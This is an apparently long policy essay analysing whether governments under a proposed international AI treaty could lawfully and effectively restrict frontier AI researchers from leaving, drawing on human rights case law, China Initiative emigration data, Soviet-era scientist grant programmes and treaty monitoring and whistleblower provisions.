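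The government could also answer the argument that travel bans are pointless because people can send secrets from home. Bartik's secrets were in documents, but much of what a lab wants from Ruth is tacit knowledge, which may pass only through personal contact, as with the TEA laser. If she can help only by working beside the new team for months, keeping her at home prevents help she could not give by phone. It also leaves her within reach of prosecutors if she breaks a ban on assistance.

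This is a good answer for a laser or a missile, but it is less convincing for AI because most people who use a data centre do so remotely. An engineer in Seattle can watch a foreign training run on the same dashboard as her colleagues abroad and tell them when to stop it. She might be less useful than someone in the room, particularly at teaching a new team, but nobody has measured by how much. Without such evidence, the government would struggle to show that the ban achieves its aim unless it also monitored her calls.

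### Secrets that belong to a company

Ruth's methods are not state secrets under present law, because ordinary classification does not cover private research. The joint project would need a new statute to meet the requirement that a restriction have a basis in law.

Calling the methods state secrets would do little to justify stopping a researcher from leaving, since merely holding state secrets is not a sufficient reason. The test doesn't require that label either. National security can be at stake when the secret belongs to a company, just as it can when a private laboratory holds a dangerous virus. The government must show that this knowledge is dangerous in the hands of this recipient.

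Private ownership creates two problems. The first is fairness, because Bartik and Soltysyak joined state programmes that had travel restrictions, while Ruth took a job at a company whose staff could live where they liked. If Parliament or Congress imposed the ban afterwards, she would have had no chance to choose another career. The second is that a joint project that sold AI services would profit from keeping rivals weak, and the Covenant does not list a country's economic interests among the reasons for stopping people from leaving. A judge would have to make sure that the project was not using security as a pretext to protect its revenue.

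It is also easier to claim that a method is secret than to prove it, because other labs may have rediscovered the method without announcing it. Ruth's general skill is not secret, and the ban could not fairly rest on it, because she will have it for as long as she keeps working.

### Does catastrophic risk change the balance?

Supporters of a ban can argue that the cases above involved smaller dangers. Suppose a catastrophe would kill a billion people, and keeping Ruth at home for a year lowers its probability by one in a hundred million. Keeping her home would then save ten lives in expectation (10⁹ × 10⁻⁸), which most people would think worth a year of one researcher's freedom to travel.

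But the same calculation would justify imprisoning her, or detaining any of the million or so people who work for the main AI hardware companies. Nobody can measure a probability of one in a hundred million, so an official could choose whatever figure made the ban look worthwhile. Judges who accepted the calculation would never find that the burden on the individual outweighed the danger.

A court might reasonably accept a lower probability that Ruth would help a dangerous programme than it would demand if the threat were a stolen car design, because the harm would be much graver, and particularly because the court could not undo it later. Judge Warren reasoned this way when he blocked the hydrogen-bomb article. But the severity of the harm is not evidence that a travel ban would prevent it, or that a milder measure would fail. If Ruth could still advise the lab by encrypted video, a ban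 would give little protection, however severe the harm.

The danger of letting a researcher leave also depends on which lab she would join. A government could make a serious case for stopping her if that lab had 100,000 H100s, but a very weak one if it had 16.

Article 4 of the Covenant also lets states suspend the right to leave when a public emergency threatens the life of the nation, but only as far as the situation strictly requires. They must proclaim the emergency and notify the other parties. The UN committee regards such measures as exceptional and temporary, so they would suit the weeks after a covert project was discovered better than a monopoly meant to last for decades.

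### Milder measures and independent judges

Before it stops anyone from leaving, a government has to consider less intrusive measures, such as paid leave, a new job or a ban on assisting foreign labs. It could also forbid travel only to particular countries. In the Berkovich case, the European Court of Human Rights thought that bans on visiting war zones might be justified as a precaution and were very different from a ban on leaving Russia altogether. A researcher could easily evade a destination ban by changing planes in a permitted country, but the ban would still allow trips elsewhere, such as to a wedding in Canada.

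The best argument for going beyond milder measures is that most of them stop working once a researcher reaches a non-member state. But the government would need some evidence that she means to break the rules, and could not assume that every researcher does.

Independent review has to be more than a formality. In Soltysyak's case, the Russian government said he should first have gone to the special commission on state secrets. The European Court of Human Rights found that he could only have asked the commission to use its powers, and would not have been a party to the proceedings. Berkovich could not do that, because the commission had stopped holding hearings in 2004 and the government then disbanded it.

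A judge deciding Ruth's case would also need a technical adviser who could say whether her methods were still secret. The people most likely to know would work for the joint project, her old employer or a rival, so all of them would have an interest in the answer. Bartik's judges faced a simpler version of this problem and deferred to his employer's security chief. A standing panel of independent researchers with security clearances could help, if the project let them see enough of its work to compare it with Ruth's methods.

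### How short is short?

AI secrets lose value quickly when the field is advancing fast. At the recent pace, Ruth's would stay valuable for about two years, so Russia's standard five-year exit ban would be far too long. But a halt on frontier research could keep her secrets valuable for roughly three times as long.

If the secret goes out of date quickly, a year or two of garden leave might provide most of the protection the government needs, and stopping Ruth at the border becomes harder to call necessary. The government has a better reason to keep her in the country if the secret stays useful for longer, but it would have to do so for years, which makes the burden on her much heavier.

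Long delays have counted against states even when they first had good reason to stop someone from leaving. In *González del Río v. Peru* (1992), collected in *leave jurisprudence*, a pending arrest warrant kept a man from leaving Peru. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted that court proceedings can justify such a restriction, but not one that had lasted seven years and showed no sign of ending.

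A defensible rule might allow a six-month restriction and one renewal, for which the government would need new evidence that the method was still secret and that the foreign lab still wanted it. An absolute limit of perhaps eighteen months would prevent the repeated renewals that Vanunu has faced. It would also let some researchers leave while their knowledge was still valuable.

### Order 841 under the same test

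China has not ratified the Covenant, so the test is only a standard of comparison. On paper, Order 841's technology clause does better than the old Russian law in one important respect, because it requires a violation and not just knowledge of secrets.

In Sinocism's translation, the clause covers breaches of export control, technology trade "or other regulations", which is a loose definition of conduct for which people can lose the right to travel. The Covenant has no exception for "industrial security" if that means only a company's market share. The clause also has no time limit, allows an exception to written notice, and does not require officials to try milder measures first, all of which would count against it.

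The approval requirement that Bloomberg reported would fail at a much earlier step, because no published law sets out who needs approval and why. China could cite Article 12(5) of its exit law, published in the *Order of the President of the People's Republic of China*, which bars departures that may endanger national security or interests. But that wording gives officials almost complete discretion.

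Stan (2026) reported on 1 December, in *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, that an American advisory had warned companies about new Chinese rules, including exit bans, and had rejected the idea that they were routine. Yet America's own departure rules are harsher than Order 841 in one respect, because they let an officer stop a foreigner from leaving on account of her scientific knowledge, even if she has broken no law.

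### Ruth and Marek's right to leave

Suppose first that Ruth and Marek's company is in Amsterdam. Both could rely on Protocol 4, which protects everyone, not only citizens. If the Dutch government stopped them from leaving because they had worked on frontier AI, they would probably win at the European Court of Human Rights, though perhaps years after the job offer had lapsed. A short-term order based on evidence about the foreign lab and the pair's plans would be more likely to be upheld, though no order of this kind has yet reached the Court.

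If the company is American, Ruth would have to rely on the Constitution. Her case would be strong if a State Department official revoked her passport merely because of her old job, but weaker if Congress had passed a narrow law and a judge had found that she was about to join a dangerous programme.

Existing American rules make Marek the easiest person to stop, but his case for leaving is in some ways stronger because he wants to go home. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that even a foreigner being lawfully expelled may choose his destination, if that country agrees to take him. The American rule allows secret evidence and open-ended orders, so it falls well short of the review the committee expects.

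The government would also have to explain why it was holding Marek while letting Ruth, who knows the same methods, board the same flight. After 2001, Britain detained foreign terrorism suspects without trial but left British suspects free. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights found this disproportionate because it discriminated between foreigners and citizens who posed the same kind of threat. An American judge would not have to follow that ruling, but stopping Marek would still protect very little if Ruth could take the methods to the lab.

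## Whether restrictions reduce departures or hasten them

Even a lawful restriction on researchers can send more know-how abroad than it keeps at home. The case for restrictions depends on the assumption that they reduce the number of people who help non-member states, even after counting those who leave or stay away because of them.

Suppose the member states announce in January that, from July, frontier researchers will need permission to leave. Marek, one of those researchers, has an offer from the lab in his home country, but he likes where he lives and keeps putting off his answer. Without the announcement, he might have put it off indefinitely. Now he has six months to leave without needing permission. He can probably come back if he regrets leaving, but he may be stuck if he stays past July, so he takes the job even though it is no better than it was in December.

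Restrictions also cause less visible losses. A graduate student in Bangalore may turn down a post in London if taking it could mean she is not allowed to go home. Citizens who already work abroad have a reason to stay there. Some of the people a government holds back will resent it enough to help a rival they would once have refused to help.

### A count of 1,000 researchers

The numbers here are purely illustrative. Take 1,000 researchers from excluded labs, and suppose that 5 per cent of them, or 50 people, would go to non-member states if governments did nothing. The number of departures a rule prevents is then:

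50 − departures before the rule starts − departures after it starts

| Case | Leave before | Leave after | Total | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | – | – | 50 | – |
| Announced rule, 3% leave early | 30 | 10 | 40 | 10 fewer |
| Announced rule, 4% leave early | 40 | 10 | 50 | None |
| Announced rule, 6% leave early | 60 | 10 | 70 | 20 more |
| Surprise rule, nobody leaves early | 0 | 10 | 10 | 40 fewer |

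Early departures can exceed 5 per cent because they include people like Marek, who might otherwise never have left. In this example, a difference of one percentage point in early departures determines whether the restriction is a modest success or a waste of effort, and no government could forecast them that precisely.

Counting departures also makes the rule look better than it is, because people who leave early take fresher knowledge with them. On the earlier estimates, a researcher with a tenfold improvement gives a foreign lab a head start of 1.8 years if she arrives at once, but only 0.8 years if she arrives a year later. If all the later departures happen a year after the rule starts, the 50 people who would leave without the rule bring a total of 40 years of head start (50 × 0.8). With the rule, 30 early leavers and 10 late ones bring 62 years (30 × 1.8 + 10 × 0.8). The rule therefore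 cuts departures by a fifth but increases the total head start by about half.

That result depends on secrets becoming outdated quickly. If a ban slowed open progress to 1.5-fold a year, the same calculation would give 235 years without the rule and 218 with it, so the rule would help slightly.

These totals are rough, since colleagues who leave together mostly know the same things. This overlap is also a problem for the rule, because stopping the sixth person from leaving a training team achieves little if the first five can teach a foreign lab most of what the team knew.

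### Surprise

A government that acts without warning avoids a rush of departures before the rule takes effect, but it can do so only with powers it already has. The US Bureau of Industry and Security used existing rules in October 2022, when it gave Americans in China's chip industry five days' notice. A joint project would need a treaty and new laws in perhaps nine countries, whose legislatures debate in public. A rushed rule would also be harder to defend in court, because human rights law requires precise, published criteria and a separate decision about each person.

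About 30,000 people left East Germany in July 1961, compared with a monthly average of about 17,000 in 1960, partly because they feared that the border in Berlin would close. The government closed it without warning on the night of 13 August. Departures fell sharply and stayed low, but only because the state built a wall and guards shot people who tried to cross it.

Legislators could reduce the rush more decently by choosing a rule that still applies to people after they move abroad. If Ruth's government bans its citizens from assisting frontier training in non-member states, she gains little by leaving in the spring, because the ban will apply to her new job from July. An exit control gives people a reason to leave early, because it doesn't affect anyone who has already left. The assistance ban would do much less to slow Marek, since his home government won't enforce it.

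### Chinese scientists under the China Initiative

There seems to be no study of scientists rushing to leave before an exit ban. The closest evidence concerns an American policy that frightened researchers but left them free to leave. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat Chinese economic espionage, but in practice it mostly pursued academics for failing to disclose ties with Chinese institutions.

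*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that the US Department of Justice openly investigated about 150 academics under its China Initiative and brought criminal charges against two dozen. One of those charged was Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Federal agents arrested him in January 2021, and prosecutors dropped all the charges a year later. The department stopped using the China Initiative name soon afterwards.

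Xie and colleagues identified departures by searching a database of more than 200 million papers for authors with common Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later published only from institutions abroad. SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?*, a Stanford brief on the version of the study published in PNAS in 2023, reports 19,955 departures between 2010 and 2021. Yearly departures rose from 900 to 2,621, with a 75 per cent increase after the Initiative began. The share of leavers who went to mainland China or Hong Kong rose from 48 to 67 per cent.

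Some of that increase would have happened anyway, because China was spending heavily on research and departures were already climbing. The 2022 draft counted only moves to China, and its figures for the separate fields add up to 370 moves in 2010, 1,062 in 2018 and 1,490 in 2021. Growth was therefore about 14 per cent a year before the Initiative and 12 per cent a year after it. In engineering and computer science, growth rose slightly, from about 12 to 15 per cent a year.

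The method also counts as departures students who publish during an American doctorate and then go home, so the count would rise if more students came. Xie and colleagues describe the number of people who left as very small relative to the population of Chinese-American scientists.

Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent between December 2021 and March 2022 and found that 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States. Among those who had held federal grants, 45 per cent wanted to avoid applying for more. But the Asian American Scholar Forum, which activists founded in response to Chen's arrest, distributed the questionnaire, and people hurt by the China Initiative were probably more likely to answer. The researchers warn that this exaggerates the harm. Those 61 per cent had only thought about leaving, though, and 89 per cent of respondents still wanted to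 contribute to American leadership in science.

Fear may outlast the policy that caused it. Junming Huang, a co-author of the study, said in Physics World's *Survey finds a third of Chinese scientists in the US feel unwelcome* that attitudes took a year to change after the Initiative began and would take longer to improve again after it ended. A joint project that withdrew an unpopular rule might not recover its reputation for years.

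The same fear also discouraged collaborations that no law had forbidden, an effect a joint project would want. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science*, a study of investigations by the National Institutes of Health, included interviews with 12 scientists, mostly in the life sciences and medicine. Most were reluctant to start or continue projects with Chinese institutions. However, most also said their own research had suffered, which is a serious harm to accept for reducing contacts that were usually harmless.

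### Resentment

One respondent to Xie's survey, an American citizen who had won a prestigious federal award, had quit his university post. He wrote that his family would have left for good if the pandemic had not stopped travel and he had not been a citizen. He was bitter and regretted having become a citizen, but he was still in the United States.

Qian Xuesen is the famous example of someone who did leave, in his case for China. According to *The American Promise*, a history textbook, American officials kept his family under constant surveillance during his five years of confinement, and China gave him a hero's welcome.

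A more recent case is Charles Lieber, a Harvard chemist whom a jury convicted of lying about his ties to a Chinese recruitment programme. Alexander Yen, writing for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, reports that Lieber has restarted his research in Shenzhen with more resources than he had at Harvard. Lieber's criminal record at home also meant he had much less to lose by leaving, though Yen explains the move only by what attracted him to Shenzhen.

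Three people are too few to estimate how often resentment matters. Even if it is rare, it could matter, because an angry expert may do more for a rival than a reluctant one. Holding someone for years and then releasing them seems particularly likely to cause that anger.

### Students who went elsewhere

The best evidence that people react before a formal restriction exists comes from *Building a Wall Around Science* (Flynn, Glennon and colleagues, 2024). The paper uses the online CVs of 129,223 doctoral students in science and engineering who started between 2008 and 2019. Like the Michigan study of noncompetes, it compares changes in two groups, in this case students with Chinese names and all other students, before and after relations between the United States and China worsened in 2016.

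Ethnically Chinese students became 3.5 percentage points less likely to enter an American programme, relative to other students. That drop is about 15 per cent of the whole-sample average of 24 per cent. Among students from top universities, the drop was 5.7 points. In a separate sample of 50,890 graduates of American institutions, 85 per cent of whom stayed in the United States, ethnically Chinese graduates became 3.6 points less likely to take their first job there.

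The decline in enrolment began in 2016, two years before the China Initiative. Flynn and colleagues also found effects on ethnically Chinese scientists from other countries, whom American enforcement was unlikely to target. They conclude that perceived hostility caused most of the harm. If so, a joint project could start losing recruits when politicians first discuss travel limits.

Many of the students went to other English-speaking countries, and enrolment in China did not increase. But Forethought's proposed founders include Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, so a joint restriction would cover those destinations too. A student in Bangalore could not avoid it by choosing Toronto over London, which would give her a stronger reason to stay out of the project's territory altogether.

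### Where AI researchers trained in China work

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 AI researchers. All had first degrees from Chinese universities, worked or studied at American institutions in 2019, and had a paper at that year's NeurIPS conference. In 2025, 87 were still at American institutions, 10 were at Chinese ones and 3 were elsewhere.

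This rate of return is low given six years of visa trouble, suspicion and a pandemic. Historically, about 90 per cent of Chinese researchers who came for doctorates stayed long term, so little had changed. The sample is small, though, and the true share who moved to Chinese institutions could be between about 5 and 17 per cent. Sheehan and Zhuang also classified institutions by their headquarters, so a researcher in an American company's Beijing office could count as having stayed.

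The 10 who moved to Chinese institutions were unusually important. Two founded companies, two took senior roles at large technology firms and five became professors at leading universities. One of the founders was Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI. A rule that prevented the nine other departures but not Yang's would look like a success in the statistics.

Far more researchers never come to the United States than leave it. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026) covers more than 10,000 authors from NeurIPS 2025. Among those with first degrees from China, 69 per cent now work there, up from 57 per cent in 2022. If the 2022 share had held, roughly 700 fewer people in the sample would have been working in China. According to the study, the likely causes are that China's AI industry has more jobs and American visas are harder to get. It doesn't estimate how much each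 contributed, and the 2022 edition used a much smaller sample.

The Hoover Institution's June 2026 update to its study of DeepSeek's researchers found that 70.3 per cent of the contributors who had worked or studied in more than one country ended up in China. This does not contradict Sheehan and Zhuang's figures, because the study started from people who had written papers for a Chinese company, many of whom would be expected to be in China. The study describes DeepSeek's workforce well, but it cannot give the rate at which Chinese researchers leave America.

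### From suspicion to a binding ban

All these researchers were free to leave, so the studies provide some evidence of how many people a hostile climate drives away or puts off, but none of how many a binding ban would stop. That evidence applies to the 30 or 40 people who leave early in the illustrative count, but the figure of 10 who leave afterwards is still a guess.

The China Initiative also singled out people by their ties to one country, and in practice largely by ethnicity. A ban that treated Ruth and Marek alike might cause less resentment in any one group but give many more people a reason to leave. Flynn's method would not work on such a ban, because it needs a comparison group that the policy does not affect.

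The data track researchers through published papers and public CVs, which works better for professors than for employees of secretive labs. Flynn and colleagues found that ethnically Chinese researchers in the United States became 10 per cent more likely to stop publishing. Some presumably moved into industry or other careers, but a scientist who joined a covert project would look the same in the data.

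### Why most researchers might stay

Supporters of restrictions can fairly reply that the backfire argument is based on a few unusual people. Most people obey the law, particularly those with mortgages, children at school and professional reputations. A researcher who broke a treaty to build frontier AI abroad might never work in a member state again, and former colleagues might regard her much as biologists would regard someone who joined a germ-weapons laboratory. That stigma doesn't exist yet, since training frontier models is currently an admired job, but a ban that most researchers thought justified could help create it.

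Researchers also move for good colleagues and interesting work. If the joint project hires most of the best people, labs outside it will have less of both to offer. In the illustrative count, hiring half of the 1,000 researchers at random, without restricting anyone, would prevent 25 departures if none of those hired later left. That is more than the announced rule prevents in the version where it succeeds.

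The appeal of leaving the project's territory depends mostly on whether China joins. By Carnegie's count, 41 per cent of NeurIPS authors work in China and 34 per cent in the United States, and Peking University is now the leading institution. If China stays out, Ruth and Marek can find excellent colleagues and plenty of computing power there, and early departures could easily cancel the benefit of a rule. If both countries join, three-quarters of these authors already work inside the project's territory. Singapore, which has two universities in the top 20, might then attract the most emigrants unless it joined as well.

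A rule that covers a few hundred people, ends on a fixed date and allows holiday travel gives hardly anyone a reason to flee. Many more people have a reason to leave if the rule has no end date and might cover tens of thousands, including some it would never have affected, because they can't tell whether they are on the list. A long public debate makes this worse, especially if foreign labs are hiring at the time. Governments could reduce the uncertainty by publishing the categories early, but people in those categories would then know how long they had to leave before the rule took effect.

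## Paying, rehiring and monitoring former frontier researchers

Offering a researcher a good job at home gives her no reason to rush abroad before a deadline and doesn't restrict her rights. A court applying the proportionality test would therefore ask whether the government had tried this before stopping her from leaving. Governments can also monitor former frontier researchers without confining them. Monitoring is more intrusive than a job offer, but it may uncover a covert project that border officers would miss.

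### Grants for Soviet weapons scientists

In 1992 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia agreed to set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in Moscow to pay former Soviet weapons scientists for civilian research. A sister centre opened in Ukraine. Many of the scientists were desperate. *Politics, bureaucracy, and the proliferation of nuclear knowledge* (Weiner, 2011) recounts that Vladimir Nechai, who directed one of Russia's main nuclear weapons laboratories, killed himself in 1996. His staff earned about $30 a month on average and had not been paid for five months.

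GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how the grants worked.

1. A team of scientists proposed a civilian project, such as a cancer drug. Their own government had to approve it and certify the team's weapons experience.
2. American officials and scientists judged the merit of the proposal and checked that it could not help a weapons programme. They rejected a rocket for launching several satellites at once because it could also have launched several warheads. They generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of each team.
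3. Once the centre's board had approved the money, its staff visited the institute at least once to check timesheets and interview scientists in private.
4. The centre paid the scientists directly, through their personal bank accounts. Senior scientists got $20 to $22 a day, tax-free, when the average Russian wage was about $4.

By December 2017 more than 76,000 people had received grants, according to ISTC's *Fact Sheets*. The centre had funded projects worth over $1.2 billion, including $569.4 million in research grants, which comes to about $7,500 a person. (A later ISTC's *Fact Sheet* puts the funding for Russia alone at about $1.5 billion, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier total.)

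Most of the scientists worked on these projects only part-time. Of the 6,544 senior scientists on American-funded projects in 2000, 207 worked 200 days or more, and three-quarters worked 100 days or fewer. The agreements let them spend the rest of the year on weapons research for their own institutes, and auditors had no right to find out what else they were doing. An AI researcher with a part-time grant could similarly advise a foreign lab the rest of the time.

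Weiner concludes that short-term contracts kept some scientists and institutes going through the worst years, but that few attempts to create permanent civilian jobs succeeded. She mainly blames the American departments in charge, which she says put their own interests first.

The centre also depended on Russia's consent. President Medvedev announced Russia's withdrawal in August 2010, and the Moscow office closed in July 2015, when the centre moved to Kazakhstan, according to ISTC's *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*. Russian officials had worried about espionage and disliked the centre's tax exemption, as WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates* explains. They also thought its work was finished, since most Soviet-era scientists had retired or died and state funding had recovered.

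A joint project could likewise pay Marek at home only if his government agreed, which is unlikely if that government wants him in its own frontier lab. It might have more success offering him a post in a third country. Since 2023 ISTC has run *Sustainable Science and Technology Partnership Grants for Vulnerable Emigre Scientists*, which funds research in countries such as Armenia and Kazakhstan and includes experts with weapons-relevant knowledge who have left Russia.

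### What Russian scientists said they would do

In *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), Ball and Gerber studied whether Western grants made scientists less likely to sell their expertise to hostile states. Ball described their survey in a lecture summarised in the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* The survey covered more than 600 physicists, biologists and chemists at 20 Russian institutes, half of whom had received Western grants. Overall, 21 per cent would consider moving to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea to work in their field. The share was 12 per cent among grant recipients and 25 per cent among the rest. Most respondents approved of controls on weapons researchers' right to work abroad.

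Ball concluded that the programmes work, but the grants may not have caused the whole difference. Scientists who won them may already have had better prospects or closer ties to the West. People who had applied and been refused would make a fairer comparison, but the 25 per cent figure combines them with people who never applied. The atomic energy ministry also kept the survey out of its institutes, so it missed many of the people who knew most about nuclear weapons.

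Saying yes to a survey question is also much easier than moving a family to North Korea. If a fifth of the 30,000 to 75,000 senior Soviet weapons scientists had gone to such countries, at least 6,000 would have moved. But Schweitzer (2000) wrote in *Swords into Market Shares* that few had sold their secrets, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories, many to become traders and handymen.

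Some scientists did try to find foreign buyers for their expertise. According to *Bioweapons from Russia* in Issues in Science and Technology, former bioweapons institute director Igor Domaradskij wrote in his memoir that he offered his services to the Chinese embassy in 1992. Nobody knows how many bioweapons scientists moved to countries of concern, so the small number of known cases is not conclusive either.

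### Operation Paperclip

After the Second World War, the United States hired German rocket engineers under Operation Paperclip. Scher and colleagues cite the programme as a precedent for controlling researchers "by simply paying them well". It brought roughly 1,600 specialists to America, partly for their skills and partly to keep them from the Soviet Union. Wernher von Braun, the best known of them, later led development of the Saturn V moon rocket.

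Paperclip did more to gain talent for America than to deny it to the Soviet Union. The Soviet authorities recruited Helmut Gröttrup, one of von Braun's colleagues, and in October 1946 moved more than 2,000 German specialists east, mostly against their will. Two years later they launched a copy of the German V-2 missile. Hiring the most famous designers did not stop the Soviet programme, because other people knew much of the same technology and the Soviets had captured equipment.

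Because they wanted to keep people from a rival, American officials also played down some recruits' Nazi pasts. Arthur Rudolph, who had managed production at a V-2 factory that used slave labour, worked on American rockets for decades before leaving the country in 1984 to avoid a court case over his past. The managers of a joint project might similarly overlook evidence that a gifted researcher had leaked secrets or ignored safety rules if they were anxious to keep him from a foreign lab.

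Operation Paperclip let engineers go on building rockets, while the Moscow centre asked weapons scientists to move to other work. A joint project could let former frontier researchers continue their work, as Paperclip did, but only those it had room for.

### The cost of paying 5,000 people

The table gives a rough cost of paying former frontier researchers, based on MIRI's estimate of 5,000 technical staff, which comes mostly from lists of contributors to AI models. Labs do not publish average pay for these staff, so the table assumes a range. The middle figure is close to the average stock award per OpenAI employee in 2025, as reported by The Wall Street Journal. The last column compares the cost with the roughly $163 billion that Meta and Alphabet, the owner of Google DeepMind, together spent on capital investment in 2025, much of it on data centres.

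| Assumed average pay | Yearly cost | Cost over ten years | Yearly cost as a share of the two companies' investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion | 1.5% |
| $1.5 million | $7.5 billion | $75 billion | 4.6% |
| $3 million | $15 billion | $150 billion | 9.2% |

These sums are small by the standards of the AI industry, but governments would have to pay them. If the programme covered 30,000 people, in line with Scher's later estimate of tens of thousands, the middle figure would rise to $45 billion a year.

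Governments might not have to match current pay for most of these researchers. Much of that pay is in shares whose value depends on frontier AI, and a ban would make those shares worth less. The ban would also leave fewer employers in member states competing for frontier skills.

A foreign lab could still outbid the project for particular people. Hiring 50 researchers at $10 million a year each would cost the lab $500 million a year. The project would not know which 50 the lab wanted, so it would have to match the offer for all 5,000, at $50 billion a year. It could instead match only the offers researchers received, but that would give every researcher a reason to seek one.

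Deciding who qualifies would be difficult too. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) found that more than half of the about 6,450 people paid by a similar US Energy Department programme had never claimed any weapons experience. Some institutes used the programme's money to attract younger scientists. An AI programme could limit payments to people who had worked on frontier training before a fixed date, so nobody could qualify by joining a lab later.

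Permission to stay in the country may matter more to Marek than money. Scher and colleagues note that in 1992 Congress offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet scientists with weapons-related expertise. A similar visa would let Marek look for other work after losing his job.

### Researchers who want frontier work

The Moscow centre paid people who could barely support their families, but a government salary would make little difference to the many frontier researchers who already have enough money to stop working. In October 2025 current and former OpenAI staff sold $6.6 billion worth of shares, and that year several researchers elsewhere reportedly turned down offers from Meta worth more than $100 million.

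Some researchers also care more about the work than the pay. If Ruth wants to train the largest models, a generous grant for medical imaging will not let her do that, but a foreign lab can. Others believe that advanced AI will cure diseases and end poverty, and may think the ban is doing harm.

The project could offer such people work close to what they did before. MIRI's draft would need experts to design ways of monitoring chips, inspect training runs and study how to make AI safe. Ruth's memory of failed training runs would be useful in all these jobs. But as an inspector she would also learn how inspections work, so if she later joined a covert project, she could help it hide from inspectors.

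Keeping a whole team together on other work is riskier, because the team could quickly return to frontier training. American officials similarly worried that grants to Soviet institutes could sustain weapons laboratories that would otherwise have shrunk.

### Interviews, job records and auditors

Paying former researchers does not show what they are doing. Under Article IX of MIRI's draft treaty, each member state would have an agency that stays in touch with researchers working near banned topics, explains the rules and punishes violations. The agency would also give researchers a secure way to report dangerous discoveries they make by accident. The treaty body could add its own checks.

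- American and Chinese officials could interview people who used to do restricted research or who now work in neighbouring fields. A researcher's home government could oversee the interview to prevent misconduct.
- Officials could keep track of where these people work.
- The United States and China could place auditors inside high-risk organisations, such as former AI labs and projects that are hard to distinguish from banned research.

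Unlike border controls, these checks can detect a covert domestic project. Suppose 30 former members of one training team quit their jobs within three months and all join a small consultancy with no obvious customers. Monitors would see the pattern in job records, and interviewers could ask what the consultancy does. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made a similar inference in 1942, when he noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and correctly guessed that they were working on a bomb.

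Inspectors would also look for unfamiliar methods in the medium-sized training runs that the draft allows. A new method would suggest that somebody had been doing banned research.

Scher and colleagues concede that a project with only a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice. A government that was cheating could also give its researchers false jobs and coach them for interviews. Few people would confess to a foreign interviewer while an official from their own government was listening.

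### Whistleblowers and asylum

Article X protects people who report violations in good faith. It covers employees, contractors, officials, suppliers and researchers, as well as relatives and close associates who are at risk. Member states may not dismiss, prosecute or blacklist them, and a confidentiality agreement cannot stop them from reporting. They can report anonymously, and member states must offer them and their families asylum, travel documents and safe transit.

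A large secret project would have many potential whistleblowers. If each member had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be about 10 per cent for a team of 10 and 63 per cent for a team of 100. But a government would choose loyal people and watch them, so the real chances could be much lower.

Exit controls could interfere with these protections. Someone who has seen a covert project may need to leave the country before she can safely report it. The draft forbids restricting a whistleblower's movement as retaliation, but a border officer enforcing a general travel ban would not know she was a whistleblower, and she would probably be unable to tell him.

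The draft also has a serious flaw in how it protects whistleblowers' identities. One paragraph allows officials to reveal their names only when strictly necessary, but another requires the treaty body to give the United States and China all the information it receives, unfiltered. If an engineer reported a secret Chinese project under her own name, her report could therefore go to Beijing. Anonymous reporting would help, but she would have to identify herself to get asylum.

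A report might not lead to an inspection either. Governments must admit inspectors within 24 hours of a decision to inspect, but that decision requires consensus on an executive council whose first members are the United States and China. Each country could block an inspection of its own territory, though the other could continue to investigate by its own means.

### Privacy and authoritarian members

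Monitoring would leave Ruth free to visit her family abroad, so it is milder than an exit ban. But officials could question her and follow her career for decades even though she had done nothing wrong. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights also protects people from arbitrary interference with their privacy, so a government would have to justify monitoring her.

Many of the people a monitoring system flagged would be innocent. Suppose 10 of 5,000 monitored researchers belonged to a covert project, and the system flagged 90 per cent of them and 2 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 9 members of the project and about 100 innocent people. That might be acceptable if a flag led to a short conversation, but not if the people flagged lost their jobs or passports.

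The interviews could also spread the know-how they are meant to contain. A Chinese official questioning an American researcher could use the interview to learn about her methods or to recruit her. If she had relatives in China, he could threaten them. American interviewers could misuse their access too.

Authoritarian governments could also abuse the tracking of researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse and that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance and restricts nuclear publications. They suggest shared international control, narrow powers and transparency as safeguards.

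The existing powers are a weak defence of monitoring, because people have good reasons to object to some of them. The safeguards are more persuasive, but shared control would offer little protection if the two most powerful members ran the interviews and received all the results. Interviewers from other member states could ask Ruth where she works and whether she trains models, without asking how. The treaty body could also delete her records after a fixed period. Those limits would protect her from the treaty's own officials, but they would not stop a member state from keeping its own secret list, as China reportedly already does.
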